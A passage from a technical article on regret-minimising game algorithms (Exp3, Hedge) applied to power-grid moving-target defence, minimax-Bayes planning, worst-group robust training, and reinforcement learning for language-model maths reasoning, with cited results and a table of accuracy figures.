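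*Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* describes a defence in which timing also matters. The attacker disconnects a transmission line and falsifies sensor readings to hide this from the control room. To make the false readings convincing, the attacker must know the lines' reactances, which determine how power divides among them. The operator can change the reactances of some lines with special devices, so the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The rows of the matrix are the sets of lines that the operator changes, and the columns are the lines that the attacker disconnects. The payoff is the extra cost of running the grid, caused either by the defence itself or by an attack that it misses.

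The experiment used a standard test grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. The operator had five possible sets of lines to change, and the attacker could attack one line at a time. When both players used Exp3, they reached the same equilibrium as an exact algorithm within 10,000 rounds. When demand was high, the operator's equilibrium strategy was to change all seven lines that had devices, which raised the generation cost by 9.85%. When demand was low, changing one line was enough, and it raised the cost by 0.8%, compared with 4.37% for changing all seven.

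In both cases the operator's strategy is a single set of lines rather than a mixture. The defence works because the operator changes the reactances about once an hour, before the attacker has had time to measure the new ones, so the set of lines does not need to be secret.

The study recommends Exp3 partly because players need to observe only their own payoffs, without knowing the game. This advantage is hard to use in a real grid, because 10,000 rounds at one an hour would take more than a year and require a steady supply of real attacks, while the game changes with the demand for power. The operator has to use a simulator instead, and with only about 100 entries in the payoff table, it is easier to compute them all and solve the game exactly.

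### A fixed but unknown environment

In minimax-Bayes planning, the second player is again Nature, but each scenario is a whole environment, usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent does not know which process it is in. The rows of the matrix are the agent's complete plans, the columns are the possible processes, and Nature's mixture is a prior over those processes.

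Androulakis and Dimitrakakis let the decision maker run weighted majority, a relative of Hedge, against a Nature that always gives the best reply. Androulakis (2014), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a master's thesis on the same problem, goes through a round in detail:

1. The decision maker turns the weights of the plans into probabilities and draws a plan.
2. Nature, which knows the probabilities but not the draw, picks the process in which the mixture earns least.
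3. The decision maker learns which process Nature picked and estimates by simulation what every plan would have earned in it.
4. The decision maker multiplies each plan's weight by $1+\ell u$, where $u$ is the plan's estimated reward and $\ell$ is the learning rate.

Nature can always reply with a single process, so the worst-case prior emerges only over the whole run, as the frequencies of Nature's picks.

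With $N$ plans, rewards between $-1$ and $1$, and exact estimates, the decision maker's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Nature has no regret because it always gives the best reply, so the duality gap is at most $2\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. With 1,000 plans, about 2,800 rounds are enough to reach a gap of 0.1.

The algorithm needs few rounds, but each one takes a lot of computation. The decision maker has to evaluate every plan in the chosen process, and Nature has to evaluate the mixture in every process. The number of plans also grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ plans that choose an action from the current state alone, and far more that also use the history. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis considered a bandit version that avoids evaluating every plan, but its regret bound grows in proportion to the number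 of plans. They report no experiments and know of no useful procedure for large problems.

Dimitrakakis returned to the question with Kleine Buening and colleagues in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Like Savage, they replace rewards with regret, because Nature could otherwise choose a process in which no plan earns anything, leaving no basis for choosing between plans.

Their methods replace the learner that has one weight per plan. For a finite set of processes, they repeatedly compute the best plan for a trial prior and discard the priors that this plan rules out. With high probability, each step removes at least a third of the remaining space of priors. For larger problems, they adjust the plan and the prior together in small steps.

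In an example with two random processes and five time steps, two different plans are best responses to the worst-case prior, and the minimax strategy mixes them. Its regret is the same whichever process is real. With 16 processes, the minimax strategy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best plan for a uniform prior. In a harder test with infinitely many possible processes, no theorem guaranteed a solution, but the minimax strategy was still the most robust across six priors. The results support using a worst-case prior in small problems, but these experiments did not use the 2014 algorithm.

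The agent can make its random choices as it acts instead of drawing a complete plan in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the fact that every mixture of plans is equivalent to one plan that randomises in this way. For instance, an even mixture of "always left" and "always right" is equivalent to flipping a coin to choose the first direction and then repeating that direction.

Repetition makes this mixture less necessary, whereas it makes a mixture against an attacker more necessary. Suppose the decision maker in the three-policy example again plays 100 rounds, but the scenario is unknown and never changes. The first reward reveals the scenario, since A gives a reward of 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. From the second round on, the decision maker can choose the better policy and get 0.9 or 0.8 every time, well above the 0.5 that the mixture guarantees. Against an adaptive opponent,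 the same switch would be a mistake, because the opponent would change the scenario as soon as the decision maker stopped randomising.

Hedging against a fixed world is therefore most valuable when the decision maker cannot revise the choice. People also disagree in that case about whether choosing at random helps. Hedging stays useful for longer when the simulator is noisy or feedback is slow.

Someone who has to make many decisions at once in the same unknown scenario doesn't need the coin. A company that must equip 100 similar sites before it learns the scenario can give A to 50 of them and B to the other 50. Its average reward is then exactly 0.5 in either scenario, if the sites do not affect each other.

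### Training data chosen by a bandit

In worst-case training, the rows are the infinitely many possible settings of a model's parameters. The columns are training examples or groups of examples, and the payoff to the column player is the model's loss, a measure of its error. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the model can still do badly on rare cases. Here, a bandit algorithm picks the data that the model currently handles worst, and the model trains on that data.

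*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) uses an early version of this approach, in which a variant of Exp3.P selects one training example per round. The model player can be any learning algorithm that makes a limited number of mistakes on every sequence of examples. The bandit draws half of its examples uniformly at random, far more than Exp3.P normally would. The extra uniform sampling worsens the guarantee by only a constant factor because some model classifies every example correctly, which keeps the model player's total loss limited.

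After the run, the program samples some of the learner's past models and takes their majority vote. If fewer than half of the sampled models are wrong on each example, the vote is correct on every example. The run takes about $m+C$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of examples and $C$ is the limit on mistakes. Training on uniformly drawn examples takes about $mC$ rounds. With a million examples and a limit of 1,000 mistakes, that is about a million rounds instead of a billion, ignoring constants.

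Worst-case training on single examples has the same weakness as a list that includes an absurd scenario, because one mislabelled example can determine the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge this and propose versions that tolerate outliers. Later work mostly takes the worst case over groups, an approach known as group distributionally robust optimisation. Averaging within each group dilutes the effect of a single bad label.

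*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of examples per round vary, for instance because human reviewers are not always available. An Exp3-style learner chooses the groups. With one example, it uses the implicit exploration of Exp3-IX. With several, it draws one group from its mixture and the others uniformly. The model player uses gradients to adjust its parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

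The two regrets again bound the gap. With $m$ groups, the method needs on the order of $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, close to the proven minimum of order $m/\varepsilon^2$. In tests with 12 to 100 groups, it needed about as many examples as a method that takes one example at a time, and on three of the four datasets it reached the same worst-group loss roughly 6 to 13 times faster than that method. These tests measure speed more than quality. On a dataset of online comments with 16 groups, the lowest worst-group loss in the comparison was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that gives every comment a 50% chance of being toxic.

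Bai and colleagues return the average of all the parameter settings in the run, which avoids the difficulty of drawing a single model at random. This works because they assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, so the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses. Averaging the parameters is the counterpart of splitting a budget between A and B. Without convexity, the average can do worse than the settings it combines. For example, if a model has one parameter $w$ and the loss is $(w^2-1)^2$, the settings 1 and $-1$ are both perfect, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by training only linear classifiers, in one case on top of a frozen language model.

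*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. The problems are grouped by how often the model has recently solved them, and a rule based on Exp3.P gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. Each batch contains problems from several groups, so the rule receives several losses at once and is closer to Hedge than to a bandit algorithm. The columns also change during the game, because problems move to other groups as the model improves.

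A separate method does not change the model's weights and uses a second Exp3.P learner to decide how many attempts the model makes at each problem, with the average fixed at four. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Uniform training | More weight on hard groups | Attempts shared out by group |
|---|---|---|---|
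| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Panaganti and colleagues prove their equilibrium guarantee for the average of the run, and only in the convex case. The guarantee does not cover their reported scores, which come from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) in each run, so the evidence for the method is the measured accuracy.

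The measured gains do not show that an adversary was necessary either. The learner that allocates the attempts is called an adversary, but it helps the model by looking for the allocation that lowers the model's loss within the budget. It improved the scores about as much as the learner that puts more weight on hard problems.
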